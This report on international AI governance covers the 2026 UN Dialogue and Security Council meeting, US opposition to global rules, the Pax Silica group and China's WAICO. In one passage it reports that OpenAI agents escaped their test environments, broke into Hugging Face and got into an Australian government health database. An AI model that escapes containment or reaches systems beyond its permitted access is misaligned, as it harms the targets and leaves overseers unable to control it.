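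Companies also take part in the UN system through other bodies. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue, the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time. Its roughly 44 members include the presidents or prime ministers of several countries, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission's first priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

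### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

Britain chaired a Security Council session on AI in July 2023, which Reuters covered in *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), and South Korea led another in September 2025. The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

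France called the meeting while it held the Council's monthly presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France first had to explain why it should discuss AI. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons.

Recent incidents helped make the case. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The scientific panel described the breach in a brief on AI agents just as the Assembly's new session opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

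Four people briefed the Council:

- Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, as well as for licensing.
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for common standards to measure what frontier models can do and how risky they are, and for secure channels to share warnings.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states verify what frontier models can do.
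- Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that his company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. It chose a Chinese model because American ones had more restrictions, as Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports.

These proposals overlap a good deal. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that both Bengio and Altman asked for incident reporting. Such reporting would be easier to agree on than licensing because it does not block releases.

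The Council could have acted on some of them. In 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution could require states to outlaw using AI to make such weapons, much as Amodei suggested. It would bind governments, which would each then have to pass and enforce their own rules for developers. The Council could also have taken a smaller step, such as asking the Secretary-General for regular reports on AI incidents.

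France convened a Security Council briefing, a meeting at which members listen to speakers and state their positions. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes speeches but no vote or joint text. Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN. The US representative, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift toward global governance, while China's ambassador called for solidarity and cooperation. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

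A binding resolution had little chance because the United States and Russia both opposed international control and could veto it. A narrow text on biological weapons might do better, because it would leave most AI development alone, no government would have to give up an AI model, and all five permanent members already belong to the treaty that bans those weapons.

### What happens in 2027

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs only had to write a summary in Geneva, but this time resolution 79/325 also requires them to hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The text will not be binding, but governments will have to negotiate it, so it will be a better test of what they accept than their Geneva speeches.

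The future of both bodies after that is undecided. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but sets a place and occasion only for 2026 and 2027, and Tanner and colleagues report that its current mandate covers just one more session. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029. The UN General Assembly can decide whether to continue either body when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. By then the UN will have a new secretary-general, and the panel will need more donations to keep working.

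## Why does the United States reject global AI governance, and what does it join instead?

The US government voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 but sent an official to the UN's Dialogue five months later. Both decisions fit its written policy. In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House tells federal agencies to argue for American positions inside international bodies and does not tell them to leave. American officials have since used much stronger language in speeches, and the State Department has formed its own group of countries focused on chips, minerals and AI exports.

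### The Action Plan on international bodies

The plan addresses global AI governance in a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which has three sentences of explanation and one instruction (AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

In the first sentence, the White House lists bodies that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI: the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU, ICANN (a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet domain names) "and others". These bodies have very different powers. The United States can block any text at the OECD or the G7 but not in the UN General Assembly, and at ICANN governments only give advice.

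The United States supports "like-minded nations working together" to develop AI in line with shared values.

In the third sentence, the White House says that "too many of these efforts" have called for burdensome regulations, promoted un-American cultural agendas through vague codes of conduct, or come under the influence of Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It gives no examples. The charge about Chinese companies fits the ITU, where several of them proposed such standards in 2019, but it fits the OECD and the G7 poorly, since China belongs to neither. The complaint about codes of conduct may refer to the G7's code for AI developers, which the United States helped write in 2023.

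Despite the section's title, only one of the accusations concerns China. A Tech Policy Press commentary concludes that regulations and codes of conduct apparently annoy the administration more than Chinese influence does.

The section ends by instructing the State and Commerce departments to "leverage the U.S. position in international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies" and push for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A country can use its position in these bodies only while it takes part in them. The White House also assumed in July 2025 that there would be some form of international AI governance, and wanted to shape it.

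Other parts of the plan show that it would accept common rules on export controls and biosecurity. On export controls, it tells agencies to develop "plurilateral" measures, meaning those among a limited group of states, while "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". If allies sell China what American companies may not, the plan recommends pressuring them with tools such as secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. On biosecurity, the White House calls it essential to work with allies so that other countries also screen for people who try to obtain dangerous pathogens.

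The administration has moved to leave other international organisations. On 22 July 2025, the day before it published the Action Plan, it announced that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, partly because of the agency's "divisive social and cultural causes". In January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, including the UN's climate panel. None of the six bodies in the plan was on that list.

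Staying in the G20 may prove useful to Washington in 2027, when Britain chairs the group. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards. The US government could block a G20 text on such standards by refusing to agree to it.

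### From a US-led resolution to a "globalist scheme"

Under President Joe Biden, the US government worked through the UN on AI. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. More than 120 countries sponsored it, including China. The non-binding resolution encouraged governments to develop rules and safeguards for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI outside the military, called for help for developing countries, and recognised the UN's role in building a global consensus.

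Axios (2025) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres used the same three adjectives in September 2025 when describing the purpose of the UN's Global Dialogue. By then, the US government was publicly rejecting what it called global governance of AI.

Vice President J.D. Vance set out the new position in February 2025 at the Paris summit, where the United States declined to sign the declaration. He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But he also said that the world needed international regulatory regimes, provided they encouraged AI instead of strangling it. The Action Plan took the same position five months later.

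The United States used stronger language on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the UN Security Council. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk, the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

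This speech is compatible with the Action Plan, because a government can argue over the wording of an OECD recommendation and still refuse to give the OECD any authority over its companies. But Kratsios did not mention the kind of international regime that Vance had asked for, at least in the passages that became the administration's standard wording.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios shortened the US position to "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He told other governments that they could put their own people first without joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or made them give up their self-determination. He also complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue, which had yet to hold its first full session.

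Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that proposals to oversee AI internationally were a "globalist scheme", and compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, which neither the United States nor China supported. Trump was still willing to discuss AI directly with China's president, Xi Jinping, whom he was about to meet.

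The next day, Kratsios returned to the Security Council and said that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or create new global structures, Borenstein and Peltz report. *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he also said that countries should improve their own ability to understand and use the technology, and that the United States was taking steps to develop it safely.

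Kratsios's position on institutions was as firm as before, but his argument about risk had become more moderate. In 2025, he had dismissed existential risk as ideology. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he argued that concern about control did not justify global rules, which one can accept while still believing that the risk is real. Trump went further and called the existential threat a "hoax", so the administration does not have one settled view of the danger.

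### The arguments against global rules

American officials tend to run several arguments together, and some are much stronger than others.

The Action Plan's first objection is to burdensome regulation. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued for rules for particular uses and sectors, because companies invest more readily when they can predict them. He also said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

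This is a reasonable argument about regulation, but most of the bodies in the plan cannot regulate anyone. The UN's Dialogue, for example, produced a summary. The argument works better against the EU, whose AI Act binds American companies. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, promised to resist the "extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulations, New India Abroad reports. He seemed to be referring to European law.

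Voluntary texts can also end up in law. The EU, for example, closely based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. American officials therefore have good reason to care what the OECD writes, even though it cannot enforce its AI principles. This supports the plan's instruction to contest such texts from the inside.

The argument about values is harder to assess because the White House does not define "American values". Other statements suggest what it means by the term. The plan directs NIST, the US standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. In New Delhi, Kratsios described climate and equity as excuses for "bureaucratic management and centralization".

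A government may reject a particular text that conflicts with its values, but the content of such texts depends on who negotiates them. In 2024, American diplomats wrote a resolution that reflected their government's values, and no country asked for a vote. Those values changed with the administration, so a future president could find the same international bodies more agreeable.

The United States rejects global AI governance because of Chinese influence. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, linked that influence to international institutions in June 2026. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him calling AI global governance a "myth" and naming both the UN and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

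China wants more influence in these bodies, but it does not control the main committee on AI standards, which has an American chair. If Chinese influence is growing elsewhere, the natural response is to send more American experts and diplomats. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the plan's aim of countering China in governance bodies. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that Washington's withdrawal from multilateral institutions and the reported loss of expert officials make an alliance harder to build.

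Kratsios's broadest argument is that AI governance has to be local, because people in different countries have different needs, and that central control in the name of safety could serve tyranny. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner praises him for defending freedom against a "globalist agenda" that would use AI to control citizens. According to *Kratsios On AI*, the Lexington Institute's summary of an article by Paul Steidler, the main point of Kratsios's 2025 speech was that the UN would not dictate American policy.

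This rhetoric has a good case behind it. Voters can remove a national government whose rules fail, but not an international regulator. Countries that try different rules can also learn from each other's mistakes, whereas a bad global rule would do damage everywhere. The scientific panel found little evidence of how well existing governance works, so the danger of choosing the wrong rule is real.

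Kratsios also cites nuclear power as a warning, arguing that many countries abandoned it out of fear and lost a source of cheap energy. The history supports his case less than it first appears to. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency at the UN. The agency opened in 1957, and its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The nuclear power industry grew rapidly for about two decades afterwards. High construction costs, accidents and national politics held it back much more than the agency did.

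Local rules are weakest against dangers that cross borders. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* gives the example of a pandemic from a new biological weapon that someone abroad develops with AI's help. American sovereignty would not keep the disease out. Axios adds that the United States may end up outside any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

Kratsios's argument about centralised control also does not apply to the more modest proposals that the Security Council heard in September 2026, such as incident reporting and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments could agree on these without giving an international body control over how people use AI.

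Trump's own, simpler reason is that the United States is winning. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that it leads China "by a lot" and will stay ahead. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three-quarters of the billion people who used the leading American platforms lived abroad.

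The lead matters to the armed forces as well. The National Security Science and Technology Strategy, which the White House published in August 2026, makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for "battlefield dominance", along with undersea and space technology. According to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), the strategy names 15 technology areas in which the United States intends to lead. It sets priorities for research and weapons and does not change the Action Plan's instruction on international bodies. It omits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although the Action Plan had called them strategically valuable.

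A country in the lead has more to lose from a limit on AI development than one that is behind, especially if its rivals cheat. Trump's argument therefore depends heavily on verification. An American government that accepts a limit takes a serious risk if nobody can check whether Chinese companies obey it, but a limit on both sides could preserve the American lead if inspectors can check. The argument does not apply to rules that don't affect the pace of development, such as incident reporting.

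The heads of the leading American AI companies do not share his view. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the risks were bigger than any one company. Their support matters because global rules would restrict their own businesses. Defenders of the administration could reply that large companies can often afford regulation that would ruin smaller rivals, which is Kratsios's point about protecting incumbents. They could also point to ABC News's observation that both companies had released new models in the short time since they called for a slower pace.

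### Pax Silica and the statement on AI opportunity

Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain group, covers the chain from critical minerals and energy to chips and models. Members sign a declaration that is not legally binding. In return, they get access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States encourages them to run joint projects and coordinate their export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*).

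Pax Silica grew quickly. India joined in February 2026, and IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported 24 member countries after a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Other counts differ slightly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties at the summit, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new countries. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

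The members of Pax Silica bring different strengths. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are important to chip production, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which have energy and money to invest. Australia and Kazakhstan have minerals.

At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate text on AI policy, which goes by several names. Helberg presented it as the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* calls it the Joint Statement on AI Opportunities. The copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the full title, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. A country can sign it without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE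 sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

The joint statement has three priorities. The signatories support regulation that promotes innovation and investment. They plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and to explore joint exports of AI technology. They also want private companies to lead, with more venture capital and research crossing borders. The wording is soft throughout ("aim to", "seek to", "endeavor to"), and the text sets no deadlines or targets.

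MLex describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is stronger than the statement's text. A government could sign the statement and keep a demanding AI law if it believed the law was good for innovation. The statement does not mention China, the UN or rejecting global governance. Germany and Japan belong to Pax Silica and also help pay for the UN's scientific panel, so at least some members see the American group as an addition to the UN's work, even though Landau used the summit to attack that work.

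In November 2026, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration aims to stop unauthorised transfers and misuse, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (PTI, 2026) reports that the partners agreed to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared task.

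| Text | Date | Who signed | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Launched December 2025 | 24 countries by late June 2026; some counts add the EU and Taiwan | Secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 countries, including some outside Pax Silica | Regulation that favours innovation, joint projects and private investment |
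| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the US | Protection of sensitive technology against unauthorised transfer and misuse |

The number of signatories falls as the subject gets closer to security. The Netherlands is a member of Pax Silica but is not among the ten that signed the declaration in San Francisco, although it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The US government needs Dutch cooperation for export controls to work, whether through the declaration or outside it.

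Washington has also considered asking its partners for exclusive loyalty. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then China's rival framework, and is the only country known to have joined both. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the opportunity statement. Stanciuc quotes its central warning: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft said that governments had to choose, but did not name China. Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change.

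The draft suggests that some officials worry about how little signatories have to do. A government that has promised only to "explore" and "endeavor" can also join a Chinese organisation without breaking its promise. If Washington wants loyalty, it will need to offer benefits that members would lose by leaving, or threaten penalties.

### Customers or partners?

A week after the Action Plan came out, Chatham House argued that the United States was looking for customers rather than partners. It saw the plan as treating the rest of the world as a market that either American or Chinese companies will supply. It said complete packages of chips, models and applications would make buyers dependent, much as offices came to depend on Microsoft's software. The Atlantic Council similarly criticized the plan for presenting partners mostly as potential customers or as obstacles to American export controls.

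The Action Plan promises American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", but gives those countries no role in deciding the alliance's rules. Deals must meet security requirements and standards that the US government approves. Allies that undercut American export controls can expect tariffs.

The US government has since tried to answer the charge. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that it wanted to avoid "vendor-lock-in", the situation in which a customer cannot easily change supplier. He told governments that American companies would build data centres for them: "They build it; it's yours." The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several new offers:

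- Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include leading AI companies from partner countries in American export packages.
- The Treasury is setting up a fund at the World Bank to help countries pay for AI.
- The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, will send people with technical skills to help run AI in public services.
- NIST will help develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

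The first offer is the most important for this dispute because it would make some foreign companies suppliers. The opportunity statement also refers to joint exports. Chatham House's criticism of the plan is fair, but it was written before any of this and does not describe everything that came later. How much has changed depends on how many foreign companies win a real share of the business, and the announcement sets no target for that.

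The World Bank fund shows that the administration is willing to use a large multilateral institution, with 189 member countries, to pay for AI even though it does not want one to regulate AI.

Helberg defends the American approach with what he calls "innovation sovereignty". He argues that a country gains little by trying to make every layer of the AI stack itself, and does better to specialise and contribute to new technology with trusted partners. This makes economic sense for most countries, since few governments could afford to replace American suppliers, and even the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips.

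Bean lists the main complaints about Pax Silica: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He still defends it as better placed than similar groups. Its flexibility is an advantage if the aim is to start mines, factories and data centres quickly, because 24 parliaments do not have to ratify a treaty first.

Specialisation among partners does not settle who sets the conditions. A country may own its data centre and train its own engineers but still need American approval for its advanced chips, as Qatar does. A small country has the same vote as the United States at the General Assembly, but its influence in Pax Silica depends on whether it has something that Washington needs.

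## Why does China back the UN and also found an organisation of its own?

China's government argues that all countries, not just the richest, should write the rules for AI, and it calls the UN the "main channel" for doing so. But China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is not part of the UN, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Every WAICO member gets one vote, whereas a small country's influence in Pax Silica depends on what it can supply.

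### What China has proposed since 2023

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN sent the initiative to the Secretary-General within days (China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

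In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a list of principles, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and obey local laws when they supply AI abroad. It wants AI technology to be made public "under open-source terms" and tested according to risk level, so that AI "always remains under human control". It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The Initiative names no country, but the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on chip sales to China the same week.

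China also supports discussions at the UN on establishing "an international institution to govern AI". The wording does not specify whether the institution would be part of the UN.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also presented the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan there. In the plan, China calls the UN the "main channel" and refers to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*. China backs the ITU on AI standards. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, sees this as an attempt to put governments in charge of the standards, with little say for companies and civil society.

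In July 2026, China submitted a position paper to a new UN forum on how states should behave in cyberspace. According to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, its main demands were that countries should be free to choose their own AI technologies, products and services, and that "No country should be forced to take sides". China also proposed a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, which is more specific than most of its earlier proposals.

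In 2023, China's idea of sovereignty meant that suppliers should obey the buyer's laws. By 2026, it also meant that buyers should be free to choose Chinese suppliers without pressure from Washington. A month later, Reuters obtained the draft State Department letter that told governments to choose.

China's call for solidarity and cooperation at the Security Council in September 2026 is compatible with these earlier texts but adds no new commitment.

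### The plans at home

These documents are for a foreign audience. Mok calls the 2025 plan a "charm offensive" and advises readers to look for China's competitive strategy in its domestic plans.

The domestic plans do mention cooperation. In the 2017 plan, the government promised to work with other countries on AI law and international rules. The "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are mostly about using AI throughout the Chinese economy, but one of their six areas is global cooperation. In that section, the government describes AI as an international public good and again calls the UN the main channel.

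Self-reliance matters more in China's current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party called for exceptional measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, which the United States already withholds or could withhold.

China's diplomacy owes much of its appeal to Chinese companies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempt to lead on governance would win little support without good models. Just before the 2026 Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked in the top three on one independent index and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times.

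### How WAICO works

Xi took the proposal to APEC's leaders in November 2025, and China stepped up its preparations in June 2026, according to CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGAIG is an AI governance research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Unlike the ITU and UNESCO, it is outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. His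 support helps China's case but does not commit the UN's members.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to more people, expand cooperation, create a non-discriminatory environment for AI development and address AI's risks. It deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. It will also promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework".

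Another function is to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it. China is by far the strongest AI developer among the signatories, so its companies are likely to benefit most. Magliveras lists no power to inspect companies or punish members.

A Council of member states will make the decisions, and a Secretariat will support it. At least two-thirds of the members have to attend. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table shows how these rules work if nobody abstains.

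| Members of WAICO | Members that must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the minimum for WAICO to start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29, the signatories of 16 July | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38, the founding members China counted in November | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but 13 out of 20 is slightly less than two-thirds. He also warns that a WAICO with three members could take decisions with a single vote in favour, but this could happen only if the other member present abstained.

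China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 members voted, it would need 12 allies to block a proposal. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the organisation and paying for its projects. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and earn revenue from projects. The agreement forbids contributions that would distort WAICO's purposes, but a donor can influence which projects go ahead without breaking that rule.

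### Who has joined, and who has not

The first 29 signatories include several large developing countries, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. India's World also lists Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Kenya. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Cuba, Venezuela and Serbia. Six members of the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, also signed: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Chatham House places all 29 in the global South, though the term fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly.

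Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

The United States, the other G7 countries and the EU's members have not joined. Neither has India, which belongs with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but joined Pax Silica in February. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, attributes the EU's absence to its different approach to regulation. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, has signed, which Ludovika overlooks when it says that the wider European region is also missing. Georgia, another candidate, signed two weeks later.

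WAICO will come into existence once three states have ratified the agreement. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, quoted the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that China was the first state to ratify. Two more ratifications were therefore needed, and it is unclear whether any had followed by early December.

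The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly. But an organisation that begins with China and two other members would not be the global forum China describes, and Magliveras doubts its future if the other signatories are slow to ratify.

### Does China want common rules?

*Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, made the official case for WAICO in November 2026. It argued that AI governance lags behind the technology, is fragmented, and gives developing countries too little say. The UN's scientific panel also reports that many developing countries are absent from the main discussions.

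The fragmentation argument is weaker. Li (2026), in *Global AI Innovative Governance*, a Fudan University journal, counts more than 50 existing AI governance initiatives. Another could worsen fragmentation, especially if the United States and the EU stay outside it. Li, who works at a Chinese think tank for international relations, recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", so that willing countries can start on practical matters now and bring the results to a wider forum later. WAICO could work this way if it shares its methods with non-members.

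China has taken some practical steps toward common testing. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese research institute for communications technology launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models. The position paper's proposal on cybersecurity tests is also consistent with common testing. In his speech on WAICO, Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems.

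China's record is good evidence that it wants shared tests and technical standards, but it gives little reason to think China would accept international restrictions on what its own developers may build. In September 2026, China did not support a call by mostly European leaders for binding safety measures.

### Influence among developing countries

Many governments ranked help with using AI above safety in the UN's consultations, and China offers that help. Chatham House reports that China plans about 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres with the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and other organisations. Xi also promised to deploy an AI system for weather warnings.

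In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová writes that WAICO mostly brings together existing bilateral projects. She expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN and new openings for its AI products.

Basu similarly expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Thirty-eight members would be about a fifth of the General Assembly, which is far from a majority but a useful start towards passing a resolution.

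In May 2026, Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. That changed in July, when countries including Brazil and Kenya signed the WAICO agreement. Signing does not show that a government accepts China's ideas about AI. Brazil and Kenya had also taken part in the G7 summit in June as partner countries, and Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica. For such governments, WAICO membership may simply be another source of training and investment.

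American critics see a danger in accepting China's help. Cronin argues in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that China's training, standards and infrastructure could make countries more dependent than its Belt and Road loans did. Supporters of American AI exports count on much the same effect when they argue that governments rarely switch platforms. Dependence on China is a real risk, but countries that buy the American stack risk becoming dependent on American suppliers instead.

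Open-weight models reduce the problem because a government that has downloaded one can run it on its own computers, and the Chinese developer cannot switch it off. Tao and Sun contrast this with June 2026, when US restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models worldwide. Blablová, who is no defender of Beijing, agrees that abrupt American policy changes may make China look like the more predictable partner.

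Chinese models have other weaknesses. Basu warns that they may censor political topics wherever people use them. Users can modify an open-weight model to change this, but doing so takes skills that many of WAICO's members are hoping to acquire. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones.

### A defence against American export controls

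China has objected to American restrictions in each of its main texts since 2023. According to Tao and Sun, it complained in the 2026 position paper that supply chains had been "artificially severed". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst whom they quote, attributes the restrictions to American anxiety that China has caught up.

WAICO can do little directly about US chip restrictions. None of its known members can replace the advanced chips that the United States keeps from China, and its Council's decisions would not bind the United States. It may still help China by discouraging other countries from copying the restrictions or shutting out Chinese products. According to the Israeli institute INSS (2026), the United States relies on its control of key technologies and supply chains, while China relies on access, training, infrastructure and multilateral institutions. China has good reason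 to compete this way because it does not control the most advanced chips.

Export controls therefore explain much of the language about monopolies and exclusive groups, but they explain less of China's decision to found WAICO, which would be useful to China even if the United States lifted every restriction.

### Rules that leave the state in control

China's emphasis on sovereignty also protects its own system. Its domestic rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a requirement few other governments would write into an international standard. China can keep this requirement as long as international rules let each state decide what AI services may generate within its borders.

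Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, writing in the CEIAS collection, argues that WAICO will help normalise this approach. He points out that China prefers government-run UN processes to ones such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role. WAICO fits this preference because its Council consists of states.

Chatham House similarly argues that China's calls for "human control" effectively mean control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. That is right about who would be in control, but the aim could still be sincere, because a government that insists on controlling its society has an obvious reason to worry about AI that nobody controls.

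The United States and Russia also defend national control of AI. Michael Kratsios, a US official, argues that AI governance has to be local, and Russia took a similar position at the Security Council. The main difference is that the United States expresses this view by attacking global institutions, while China supports institutions that don't interfere with national control.

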